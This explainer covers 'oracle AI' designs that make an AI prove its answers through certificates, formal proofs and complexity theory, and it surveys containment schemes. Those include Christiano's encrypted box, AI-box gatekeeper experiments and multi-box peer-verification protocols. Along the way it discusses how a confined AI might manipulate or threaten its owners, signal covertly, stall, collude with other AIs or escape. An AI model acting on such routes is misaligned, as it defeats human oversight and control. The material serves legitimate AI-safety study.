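# Oracle AI that must prove its answers: certificates, formal proofs and reproducible evidence

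## The proposal and the five things it assumes

An oracle AI is an AI that only answers questions, so it affects the world only through the people who read its answers. By this definition, a pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle. Researchers considered the oracle as one possible design for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises, compares the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and the "sovereign", which acts by itself to pursue long-range objectives.

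Restricting an AI system to answering questions does not make its answers correct or harmless. One proposal therefore adds the rule that people accept an oracle's answer only if it comes with something that they, or a simple program, can check. This may be a formal proof, a smaller piece of data called a certificate, or a run or experiment that independent people can repeat with the same result. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version called "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof.

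In this proposal, an "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions, but the word has other senses. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, distinguish a superintelligent system of this kind from a "domain-specific oracle", a component that a larger system queries for one kind of task. In complexity theory, the study of how much work computations take, an oracle is a source of answers that a computation may consult; *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives human judgment and the web as examples.

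### Finding an answer and checking it

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a high-school mathematics contest, held around 1960, that allowed five minutes to factor the number 8,051. The plain method is to try possible divisors in order up to the square root, which is about 90. Someone who tries only primes reaches the first divisor, 83, on the twenty-third attempt. The trick is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares a² − b² equals (a − b) × (a + b), which here gives 83 × 97. Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, turned to trial division too late and missed the problem. Someone who is given 83 and 97 needs neither method and can check the answer with one multiplication.

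The example contains all the parts of the proposal. The prover, which in the proposal is the oracle, is the untrusted party that finds an answer and supplies the evidence for it. The checker is the trusted program or procedure that accepts or rejects the evidence. In the example, it multiplies two numbers and compares the product with 8,051. A certificate is data, supplied with an answer, that lets the checker confirm the answer with far less work than finding it. If the question is "Is 8,051 prime?", the answer is "no" and the certificate is the pair 83 and 97. Complexity theorists call the checker a verifier, and NP is their name for the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates of this kind.

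Certificates exist for much less obvious questions. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a tutorial example that can be retold as a seating problem. A host wants to place guests at two tables so that no two people who quarrel sit together. If a program answers that this is possible, the certificate is the seating plan. If it answers that this is impossible, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom quarrels with the next. Going round the ring, the guests must alternate between the tables, and since their number is odd, the last guest sits at the same table as the first, with whom they also quarrel. The host only has to follow this argument and check that the quarrels in the ring are real, without knowing how the program found the ring or that every impossible case contains one.

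### Formal proofs, proof assistants and kernels

Many questions have no ready-made certificate, so the evidence has to be a proof. Mathematicians usually write proofs for one another and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written so that a program can check it against fixed logical rules. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes the standard as exhaustive checking "at the level of the foundations of math". The number of steps makes this impractical by hand, so people use proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known.

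A proof assistant is a large piece of software, but only a small part of it, the kernel, checks proofs. The slide deck *Lean* illustrates this with the claim that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k for which n = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts a proof that supplies k = 1, since 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and immediately rejects one that supplies k = 2. People and AI systems build long proofs with whatever automation they like, some of it intricate and possibly faulty, and the kernel then checks the finished proof. A kernel can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the Metamath system that takes up 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

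Until recently, formal proofs took so much work to write that the proposal would have been mostly theoretical. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that took 11 days to generate.

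The kernel checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement means what its readers suppose. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, tells users to keep these two questions separate. Suppose someone setting up the example above mistypes the definition, so that a number n is odd when n = 2k. The kernel will then accept a proof that 4 is odd. The proof is valid, and the theorem is true under that definition. Only a person who reads the definition and knows what "odd" is supposed to mean can find the mistake.

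### Truth and safety as separate aims

People want checkable answers both to know that an answer is true and to stay safe from a system that may be hostile. Discussions of oracles often conflate these two reasons.

McConnell and colleagues are concerned with false answers caused by bugs, where a program written in good faith returns a wrong result and the user has no way of noticing. The post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* instead imagines a genie more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined, which hates its owner and wants to destroy civilisation. The genie is confined to a bottle and can affect the world only by speaking through a filter that the owner controls. It might give false answers, but talking to it might be dangerous even if every sentence were true. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls social engineering, the manipulation of people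 through what one tells them, a confined oracle's most dangerous tool. The paper cites experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and other people played its gatekeeper, earning $10 if they kept it in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let the AI out in three of five attempts.

An oracle can meet either aim without meeting the other. A harmless oracle may give a false answer because of a bug, and a hostile one may give a true answer that does damage. For example, Pomerance mentions that the security of some cryptographic systems depends on the supposed difficulty of factoring large numbers, so anyone who had the correct factors of the right number could break the code. Multiplication would confirm those factors as readily as it confirms 83 and 97.

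Proof checking has also had to account for deliberate deception. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes "honest" proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit faults in the system. It recommends stricter checks for malicious attempts and includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in that category.

### The argument

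Set out in full, the proposal is an argument with five premises.

1. The formal question says what the asker means.
2. A correct answer has evidence that is cheap to check.
3. The checker accepts only valid evidence.
4. An accepted answer gives the prover no useful influence and does no harm of its own.
5. Enough important questions meet the first four conditions.

If all five premises hold, people can put important questions to an oracle they do not trust, act on the answers that pass the check, and discard the rest. A faithful question and a sound checker (premises 1 and 3) together ensure that the answers the asker accepts are true. If either fails, the asker ends up with false confidence. Safety also requires premise 4. The scheme's usefulness depends on premises 2 and 5. Without them, it would take too many resources to run, or would work well only on questions that matter to hardly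 anyone.

**The question (premise 1).** The specification formally states what the prover has to prove, or what a program has to do. The specification gap is the difference between that statement and what the asker meant. Even a simple request for "two whole numbers whose product is 8,051" has such a gap, because 1 × 8,051 passes the check but is useless. The asker has to add that both numbers exceed 1, and harder questions may need many such additions. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write specifications with AI assistance. Avni and colleagues treat the correctness of the specification as a separate problem outside their framework.

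**The evidence (premise 2).** Checking an answer only has to be easy compared with finding it. In 1994, Pomerance's factoring method, the quadratic sieve, was used to factor a 129-digit number. Long before, a *Scientific American* column had reported an estimate that this would take 40 quadrillion years. A computer can check the factors in an instant by multiplying them together. The premise is less obvious for negative answers. Solvers are programs that search for a way to meet a list of conditions. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) observes that a solver that finds a way can simply display it, but when a solver reports that no way exists, "there is nothing to inspect" unless it also produces a proof.

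**The checker (premise 3).** This property is called soundness. A sound checker never accepts evidence for a false statement, or does so only with a stated small probability. It may still reject a valid certificate, in which case the asker only loses a usable answer.

**The effects of an answer (premise 4).** An oracle can exert influence through a detail as small as the order of two factors. If it finds the factors of 8,051, it may return 83 × 97 or 97 × 83. Both pass the check, so the order could serve as a one-bit signal. Requiring the smaller factor to come first removes this choice and leaves a canonical answer, meaning the one correct answer that a fixed rule selects. The premise also covers harm from the content itself, as when the factors break a code. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers requiring all output from a possibly malign source to be a machine-readable proof,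 on the thought that "perhaps there is no way for any valid output to be harmful". It judges the approach unlikely to work because any such filter probably has weaknesses, especially if people ever see what comes through it.

**The reach of the method (premise 5).** Opinions differ most on this premise. *Conditioning Predictive Models* holds that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro believe formal models can precisely describe physical, digital and even social systems, and they want laboratories, drones and the chips that run AI to meet provable safety requirements.

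### What the proposal does without

None of the five premises concerns the prover's goals. Much AI safety research goes into alignment, the effort to give AI systems aims that people would endorse, but the proposal is meant to work whether or not that effort succeeds. Tegmark and Omohundro write that when an AI supplies proofs that its recommended actions are safe, people can validate those proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the system that generated them.

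Users also don't have to understand how the prover works. McConnell and colleagues list this as an advantage of certificates, since users can rely on methods far beyond their own competence as long as they can see why the certificate proves the answer. It doesn't matter whether 83 came from trial division, the difference of squares or a lucky guess. The prover doesn't even have to be reliable. One that fails nine times in ten wastes effort, but the checker rejects its wrong answers.

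The proposal judges each answer by its own evidence, regardless of the record of the system that produced it. Some other safeguards instead try to establish whether the oracle itself is trustworthy. For example, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking the oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then testing a random selection of the answers, perhaps a thousand, to estimate how trustworthy the oracle is.

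However, the asker must still trust other things. Philipp has built such a system for checking solver answers, in which AI agents write all the code and proofs and no person reviews either. His published list of what the user must still trust includes the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle, the tools that turn its definitions into running programs, a few small programs that read input files, and the human review of the specifications. The guarantee does not cover attacks on the hardware or operating system.

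## How the proposal developed from 2010 to 2026

In an early version of the proposal, the AI submits a whole new AI for checking. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), the cryptographer Paul Christiano, later an AI alignment researcher, imagined a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal is clever enough to design a "friendly" AI, the usual term at the time for one whose aims are good for people, but is not friendly itself. Christiano also supposed that researchers have a test for friendliness. The test may miss some friendly AIs, as long as a computer can automatically confirm the good behaviour of some class of programs.

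Christiano thought it too optimistic to simply run Hal, test whatever it submits and discard anything that fails, even if no person ever reads Hal's output. A running computer gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. He wanted a cage in which Hal could think without affecting anything outside, with a tamper-proof "arbiter" inside the cage to apply the test.

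### How the box works

Christiano's cage used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. In a simplified example, a shopkeeper wants a stranger to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. The shopkeeper adds a secret 1,000 to the first and a secret 2,000 to the second. The stranger adds the resulting 1,003 and 2,004 and returns 3,007, and the shopkeeper subtracts 3,000 to get 7.

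A fully homomorphic scheme does this for every computation, because every program can be broken down into simple logical operations that the scheme can carry out on encrypted data. Anyone can encrypt data and compute on it with a published key, but reading the result takes a secret key. Craig Gentry had recently shown that such a scheme exists, provided that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard to solve in practice. The encrypted data can be a program, since a program is data for the software that runs it. Christiano's procedure has five steps.

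1. The owners encrypt Hal and any information it needs, and run it well away from the secret key.
2. Hal writes a submission, which also comes out encrypted.
3. After a fixed time, the owners delete Hal.
4. The arbiter tests the submission in its encrypted form. The owners decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether Hal submitted a certifiably friendly AI.
5. If it did not, they do nothing more. If it did, they run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only the message it produces.

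This scheme reverses the usual purpose of encryption by protecting the outside world from Hal. If Hal could influence anything outside in a detectable way, an observer could tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. One commenter suggested that Hal might still signal in a kind of Morse code by pausing and resuming its work. The reply was that an encrypted program has no way to pause, because the machine goes through the same operations whatever Hal is thinking. It doesn't matter how much that machine leaks, because only the computer that holds the secret key has to be secure.

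Christiano guessed that, with the cryptography of 2010 and dedicated hardware, the protection would make a program in the box run a couple of billion times slower than normal. He thought that researchers who took up the problem might reduce the slowdown to about a hundredfold.

### Objections to the box

Many of the comments concerned the test for friendliness. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the plan is useful only if people can prove that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence is friendly, but cannot build a friendly AI themselves. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind would help well-meaning programmers preserve their intentions while an AI rewrote itself, but would be too weak to vet a finished AI from a hostile source.

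Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need only a formal language that can express friendliness, and could leave the search for a proof to the AI. He admitted that expressing friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem. His reply therefore relies on premise 2, that evidence is easy to check, but does not establish premise 1, that the formal question matches what people mean.

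A commenter added that the test must not produce a single false positive, since a superhuman mind would be searching for a bad program that passes. Christiano called the test, rather than the quarantine, the weak point of the scheme. But he did not accept that Hal could corrupt the arbiter, because Hal could only leave it a string of bits of a fixed length, and the owners would delete Hal before the arbiter started work. His rule was to use only an arbiter simple enough for people to prove correct.

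Hal might also refuse to cooperate, which would make the scheme useless but not dangerous. One commenter compared Hal to an inventor whom a dictator has imprisoned and ordered to build a superweapon, and who stalls with impressive prototypes while looking for a way to escape. Others replied that Hal has nobody to show a prototype to. Hal could still benefit from submitting nothing, because people may then try again with a similar design, and that second AI would be more likely to serve Hal's goals than a friendly AI would.

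Another objection was that the owners might decrypt a rejected submission out of curiosity. Christiano agreed that this was a problem and hoped to replace the secret key with a limited one that opens only accepted output. Another commenter thought Hal could put pressure on the owners without sending anything, because owners who believe that it can create and torture humanlike minds inside the box have a reason to release it as soon as they switch it on. Christiano answered a similar worry by saying that such threats can work on people before anyone builds an AI, and that the box does not make them worse. In a much later comment, he wrote that the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

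### From safe minds to single answers

Christiano had meanwhile added a more modest plan to the post, after many readers objected that certifying friendliness would be extremely hard. People could ask the boxed AI to solve an ordinary problem and look at the answer only if it passed a check. In the comments he gave the example of asking for a short program that correctly predicts some physical data. An arbiter for this task is easy to write, because it only has to measure the program's length and compare its predictions with the data. He took the idea further in December 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*

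Early academic work on oracles paid more attention to the oracle's power over its users than to whether its answers were true. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) warned that an oracle could guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that would persuade them to give it power. Sarma and Hay list remedies researchers had proposed, such as physical isolation, allowing only yes-or-no answers, and resetting the oracle after each question. These limit what an oracle can do or say, but they do not test whether an answer is true. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* came closer to such a test with its random spot checks of answers.

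Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) allowed that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differ from its users', according to the summary in *Superintelligence 15*. The book also includes a way to check such an oracle, which Carlson describes in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021). People ask several AIs the same question, keep them from communicating, and compare their answers. People can do this without understanding the answers, but agreement is good evidence only if the AIs have no other way to coordinate.

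In 2017, Sarma and Hay examined computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica and Maple, which were already in use. These systems solve equations and simplify formulas, so they are primitive oracles for mathematics, but they make mistakes. For example, the integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) for every n except −1, where the formula divides by zero and the right answer is the logarithm of x. A system that derives the general formula and then substitutes n = −1 gives a meaningless result. Sarma and Hay worried that a larger AI system could exploit such flaws to manipulate its users.

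Their remedy was to join computer algebra to proof assistants. Earlier research had combined the two to prove that n⁵ is at most 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. The proof assistant Isabelle set up the argument, which goes from each number to the next, and Maple expanded (n + 1)⁵. Neither program could have finished the proof alone. However, such a proof is only as reliable as Maple's algebra. A system called HOLCAS avoids this problem by having a proof assistant prove every simplification, but extending this to all of computer algebra would mean redoing many hundreds of person-years of work. Sarma and Hay also suggested a separate proof checker for the combined system, which might remove the need to repair the algebra software.

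By 2019 people were suggesting that a superintelligent oracle be asked for formal proofs. The post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask one. Among the designs it considered was the "counterfactual oracle", which is scored only when no human sees its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating the reader. This design needs an automatic way to score answers. James Giammona proposed asking for a machine-checkable proof of an important theorem, with a penalty of 1 if a theorem prover rejects the proof and 0 if it accepts it. *Oracle*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses a related AI that only reports whether theorems have proofs, and says that nobody can see how it would "save the world".

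More recent work trains models to prove their answers. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025) describes how to train "Self-Proving models", which try to prove to a checking algorithm that each output is correct. Models are usually judged by their average accuracy, but a model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about the question a user has just asked. A sound checker protects the user on every question, even if the model is badly trained, though it does not make the model itself more trustworthy. For this reason, *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* objected when one group presented checking all outputs as "trustless alignment", and called it boxing, which means controlling the boundary between an AI and the world.

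### AI systems that check other AI systems

Some researchers kept the older aim of proving a whole AI safe, but wanted other AI systems to do the checking. Carlson expects a rapid succession of artificial general intelligences, each far more powerful than the one before. People might check the first generation, but each later one would have to prove its safety to its weaker predecessor. Carlson proposes doing this with interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier asks a stronger prover random questions. In one of Carlson's examples, a colour-blind verifier holds two wallets that the prover says are red and green. Behind her back, she either switches them or leaves them as they are, then asks which is which. A prover who cannot see the difference has less than a one in a thousand chance of guessing right ten times in a row.

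Before a verifier can test whether an AI is safe, someone has to express safety in a form that can be checked. Carlson treats an AI's rules of conduct as axioms and assigns a different prime number to each axiom and to each rule for combining them. Each action's number is the product of the primes used to derive it. If two axioms have the numbers 2 and 3 and the rule that combines them has the number 5, the action's number is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, and a verifier can confirm by division that the action depends on those axioms. This shows which axioms and rules produced an action, but not whether the axioms describe good conduct. Carlson concedes that people generally cannot state ethical axioms precisely at present.

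Carlson also describes a test that an AI must pass before it leaves its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. An automatic contract compares the AI's ethics module with a protected reference copy and authorises release if they match. This would release the AI itself, whereas Christiano would have allowed out only a single message. The evidence is also weaker, since a matching module does not prove that the rest of the AI obeys it. Carlson calls these methods necessary but not sufficient for human safety.

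Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, removes people from the checking on the grounds that they are slow, may not be able to follow the proofs and could be tricked by them. Several very different superintelligences are kept in separate boxes and modify themselves until they are aligned. Each can then submit a proof, in ordinary language, that it is aligned, and outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software. The others declare the proof valid or point out a flaw, without seeing one another's verdicts. They earn reputation for correct verdicts and lose it for wrong ones. If an AI is reported for hiding messages in its submissions and its peers confirm the report, it is terminated. To be released, an AI needs a high reputation and the approval of several other AIs with high reputations.

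Negozio compares deciding which verdicts are correct to the problem of a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will agree, but liars who haven't prepared an answer probably won't. The protocol treats the majority verdict of the "consistent group" as the truth. This group is the largest set of AIs in which every pair agrees more often than a chosen threshold.

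A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which this group consists of exactly the honest AIs. Suppose there are ten AIs, at least two of them honest, and each honest one errs independently on 5% of items. Two honest AIs then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. With a threshold of 70%, the method has less than a 0.5% chance of picking the wrong group after 500 items.

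The protocol depends mainly on its assumption about dishonest pairs, which is doubtful. Two dishonest AIs that approve every proof will agree on all of them without communicating. If enough AIs did so, they would form the largest group, and the protocol would treat their approval as the truth. "Approve everything" is an easy policy to arrive at separately, although Negozio argues that very different minds have no way to settle on the same falsehood. The protocol also assumes that the boxes are secure, and Negozio acknowledges that keeping many superintelligences raises the risk that at least one escapes.

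### Proofs attached to actions

Another line of work requires proof when an answer turns into an action. The most ambitious version is Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems, which would make certain harms impossible under the laws of physics, as Tegmark explains in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. The proof-carrying output of Avni and colleagues has the narrower purpose of showing that a particular decision followed a published rule and keeping a record that nobody can later deny.

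The three case studies are tax computation, self-driving vehicles and automated recommendations. In the tax case, an authority publishes the tax rules in a form that a program can check. The AI receives the taxpayer's signed documents and returns the amount due, with a proof that this amount follows from the documents under the rules. Independent validators check the proof. Before anyone acts on the result, the person or company responsible enters a dated cryptographic commitment in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment fixes the question, rules, answer, proof and validator version, but keeps them private until an auditor asks to see them.

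Christiano's arbiter was meant to contain a hostile AI. The ledger also guards against dishonesty by the people who use the AI. It stops a company from acting first and finding a justification later, or from replacing the proof it relied on with a better one. A formal proof alone does not prevent this, because it includes no reliable record of when someone checked it or what they did next.

In exchange, the method covers much less than friendliness. Avni and colleagues limit it to rules that a program can always decide, stated in a restricted form of logic or as conditions on signals over a limited period, such as a vehicle's speed during a journey. It does not cover free-form prose or verify that the inputs are authentic. If a taxpayer supplies a forged payslip, the AI can still prove that it applied the rules correctly to the figures on it.

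## Certificates: which computational questions have short, checkable answers

Premise 2 of the proposal is that a correct answer has evidence that takes little computation to check. Whether this is true depends on the question, and often on whether the answer is yes or no. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying its factors, 83 and 97. The evidence a prover could supply to show that 83 is prime is less obvious.

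### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

Complexity theorists make this precise with the class NP. A yes-or-no problem, such as "Is this number a product of smaller ones?", covers infinitely many questions, one for each input. Let n be the length of the input, for example its number of digits. The problem belongs to NP if there is a checker, and a polynomial in n (an expression such as n² or 5n³), for which three things hold:

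- If the right answer is yes, the checker accepts at least one certificate whose length is within the polynomial.
- If the right answer is no, the checker rejects everything.
- The checker always finishes within a number of steps given by the polynomial.

Theorists use polynomials as the limit because polynomials grow slowly compared with the number of possibilities in a typical search. When n is 100, n³ is a million, but there are about 10³⁰ ways to make 100 yes-or-no choices. P is the class of problems that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P also belongs to NP, because the checker can compute the answer without using the certificate.

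In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If such a group exists, the list of names is a certificate, and the checker only has to look up 44,850 friendships (300 × 299 / 2). If no such group exists, it is hard to say what the employee could show. A proof would have to establish that every possible group of 300 includes two people who are not friends, and there are far too many groups to go through.

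Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates make up the class coNP. It is usually harder to certify that something doesn't exist than that it does, because a single example proves existence, while a proof of nonexistence must rule out every candidate. Sometimes a short argument rules them all out together, as the odd ring of quarrelling guests does for seating plans with two tables. Nobody has found anything comparable for groups of friends, and most theorists expect that NP and coNP are different.

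### Proving that nothing is better

An optimisation problem involves both kinds of claim, because a plan is the best possible only if it works and no better one exists. For linear programs, a large family of such problems, both claims have short certificates.

Suppose a bakery makes x trays of bread and y trays of cake, and earns 3 on each tray of bread and 2 on each tray of cake. It wants to make 3x + 2y as large as possible within these limits:

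- **Oven:** each tray takes an hour and there are 4 hours, so x + y is at most 4.
- **Butter:** a tray of bread takes one pack, a tray of cake takes three, and there are 6 packs, so x + 3y is at most 6.
- **Yeast:** there is enough for 3 trays of bread, so x is at most 3.

The bakery can make part of a tray, but x and y cannot be negative.

An oracle recommends 3 trays of bread and 1 of cake. The baker can easily confirm that this plan stays within all the limits and earns 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. To show that no plan earns more, the oracle also supplies a multiplier for each limit: 2 for the oven, 0 for butter and 1 for yeast. Doubling the oven limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the yeast limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left side is now the bakery's income, so these two lines of arithmetic show that none of the infinitely many plans within the limits earns more than 11.

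Other multipliers may give a weaker result. Three times the oven limit gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and since y is not negative, 3x + 2y is also at most 12. This is true but doesn't rule out a plan that earns 11.50. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest ceiling is another linear program, called the "dual" of the original. If u, v and w are the multipliers for oven, butter and yeast, the dual is to minimise 4u + 6v + 3w, where u + v + w is at least 3, u + 3v is at least 2, and none of the multipliers is negative. By the duality theorem, if a linear program has a best value, the lowest ceiling equals it, so a matching certificate exists. There may be several. Half the oven limit, half the butter limit and twice the yeast limit also add up to 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

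This guarantee does not hold when the answers have to be whole numbers. Suppose a host has ten possible guests, all of whom quarrel with one another, and wants to invite as many as possible without inviting two who quarrel. The host can invite only one. In a linear program, each guest gets a number, 1 for invited and 0 for not invited, and the numbers of any two guests add up to at most 1. No combination of these limits can prove an upper bound below 5, because giving every guest the number ½ satisfies them all and adds up to 5. A different argument easily shows that the answer here is 1, but no known method gives short proofs for every whole-number problem.

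### Certificates that a number is prime

In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime number has a short certificate. To certify a prime p, the prover supplies a number g for which gᵖ⁻¹ is the first of the powers g, g², g³ and so on to leave remainder 1 when divided by p. The first p − 1 powers then leave p − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with p. These must be all the numbers from 1 to p − 1, so p has no divisor smaller than itself except 1.

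The checker only has to test the power p − 1 and the powers (p − 1)/q, for each prime q that divides p − 1. This is enough because if g to the power p − 1 leaves the remainder 1, and some earlier power does too, then at least one of the powers (p − 1)/q also leaves 1. For 83, the prover can supply g = 2 and the factorisation 82 = 2 × 41. The checker finds that 2⁸² leaves the remainder 1, while 2⁴¹ leaves 82 and 2² leaves 4, so 83 passes the test. Repeated squaring makes such calculations quick even when p has hundreds of digits.

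The check assumes that 41 is prime, so the certificate for 83 must contain one for 41. The certificate for 41 uses g = 6 and the factorisation 40 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5, and it contains a smaller certificate for 5. The numbers shrink so fast that the length of the complete certificate grows only roughly as the square of the number of digits in the original prime.

Pratt's method also supplies "no" certificates for factoring. To prove that 8,051 has no divisor from 2 to 82, a prover can give its factors, 83 and 97, with a certificate that each is prime. This is enough because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Having short certificates for both "yes" and "no" does not by itself provide a fast way to find the answer. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primality in 2002, so a checker no longer needs Pratt's certificate. Nobody has published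 a comparably fast way for ordinary computers to find factors.

### Proofs that a formula has no solution

Solvers work on logical formulas, which are lists of conditions such as "a or not b", where each letter is either true or false. A choice of values that meets every condition is called a satisfying assignment, and it serves as the certificate. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition has three alternatives. 3-SAT is "NP-complete", which means that every problem in NP can be rewritten as a 3-SAT formula. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including the search for groups of friends, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

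Showing that a formula has no solution requires a proof. For example, no assignment can meet all four of the conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", because the first two together require a to be true and the last two require it to be false. This method, called resolution, merges two conditions that disagree about one letter into a new condition without that letter, and stops when it reaches a contradiction. A simple program can check each step.

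Every formula without a solution has a resolution proof, but it may be very long. In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas that encode the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. He showed that their shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with n. A proof system that also allows new abbreviations has short proofs for these formulas, so the length of a certificate depends on which rules the checker accepts. If some efficiently checkable set of rules gave short proofs for every formula without a solution, NP and coNP would be equal.

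In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed how large such a proof can be. They asked whether the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². They found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The colouring needs one bit per number, which is less than a kilobyte in total. The proof that no colouring exists takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so the proof is still tiny compared with a list of them all. The team also published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild the full proof, though this takes more computing.

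### Algorithms that certify every answer

A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate with every answer. The seating program that returns either a plan or an odd ring is one example. Another finds the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 30, and returns 6 along with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The user can check that 6 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. Euclid's method for finding the divisor also produces this equation if the program records a few extra numbers at each step.

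In a trivial sense, any program with a proof of correctness can become a certifying algorithm. Its certificate consists of the program, that proof and a complete record of the run, but checking the record may take as long as running the program again. Solver logs can have a similar drawback. A solver can easily produce a proof by recording each condition it derives during its search, but a long search leaves a long proof, which may take about as long to check as the search took. Checking such a proof protects the user against bugs in the solver but saves little work.

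### What the slogan owes to P and NP

People often sum up the case for certificates by saying that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For problems in NP, checking takes polynomial time by definition. The P versus NP question is whether finding always does too. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) puts it informally as whether "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable".

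If P equals NP, a polynomial-time program can find a certificate whenever a short one exists. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow explains that such a program could also find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. This would not weaken premise 2, since certificates would be as easy to check as before. If the program were fast enough to use, people would have less need for an untrusted oracle, because they could run a search program they trusted.

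The question of whether P equals NP was still open on December 3, 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the two are not equal. They disagree about how soon a proof might come. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Basu and Sabin quote another leading theorist, Scott Aaronson, who wrote in late November that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off.

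AI systems have already settled several problems related to P versus NP. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to a solution. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different.

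The VP and VNP result concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables they also differ only in signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the new proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the permanent. For an n-by-n table, Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as roughly 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), far below the about 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes. The result does not settle P versus NP, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), because ordinary programs may be much more powerful than calculations that use only addition and multiplication.

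*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt on P versus NP itself, run on a website where AI agents must get every claim past the proof assistant Lean. After about twenty hours they had 457 checked lemmas, or intermediate results, but Maier sees no sign in these numbers that the answer is any closer. Lean guarantees only that each lemma is true, so a lemma can pass without being useful.

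Even if P and NP differ, checking an answer is not always much easier than finding it. Adding two numbers is about as easy as checking their sum. A certificate that the first player can force a win in a complicated board game may be exponentially long, because it may need a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves. A checker that can question the prover can still verify many such claims, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. Whether plans and research are easier to check than to produce is a separate dispute.

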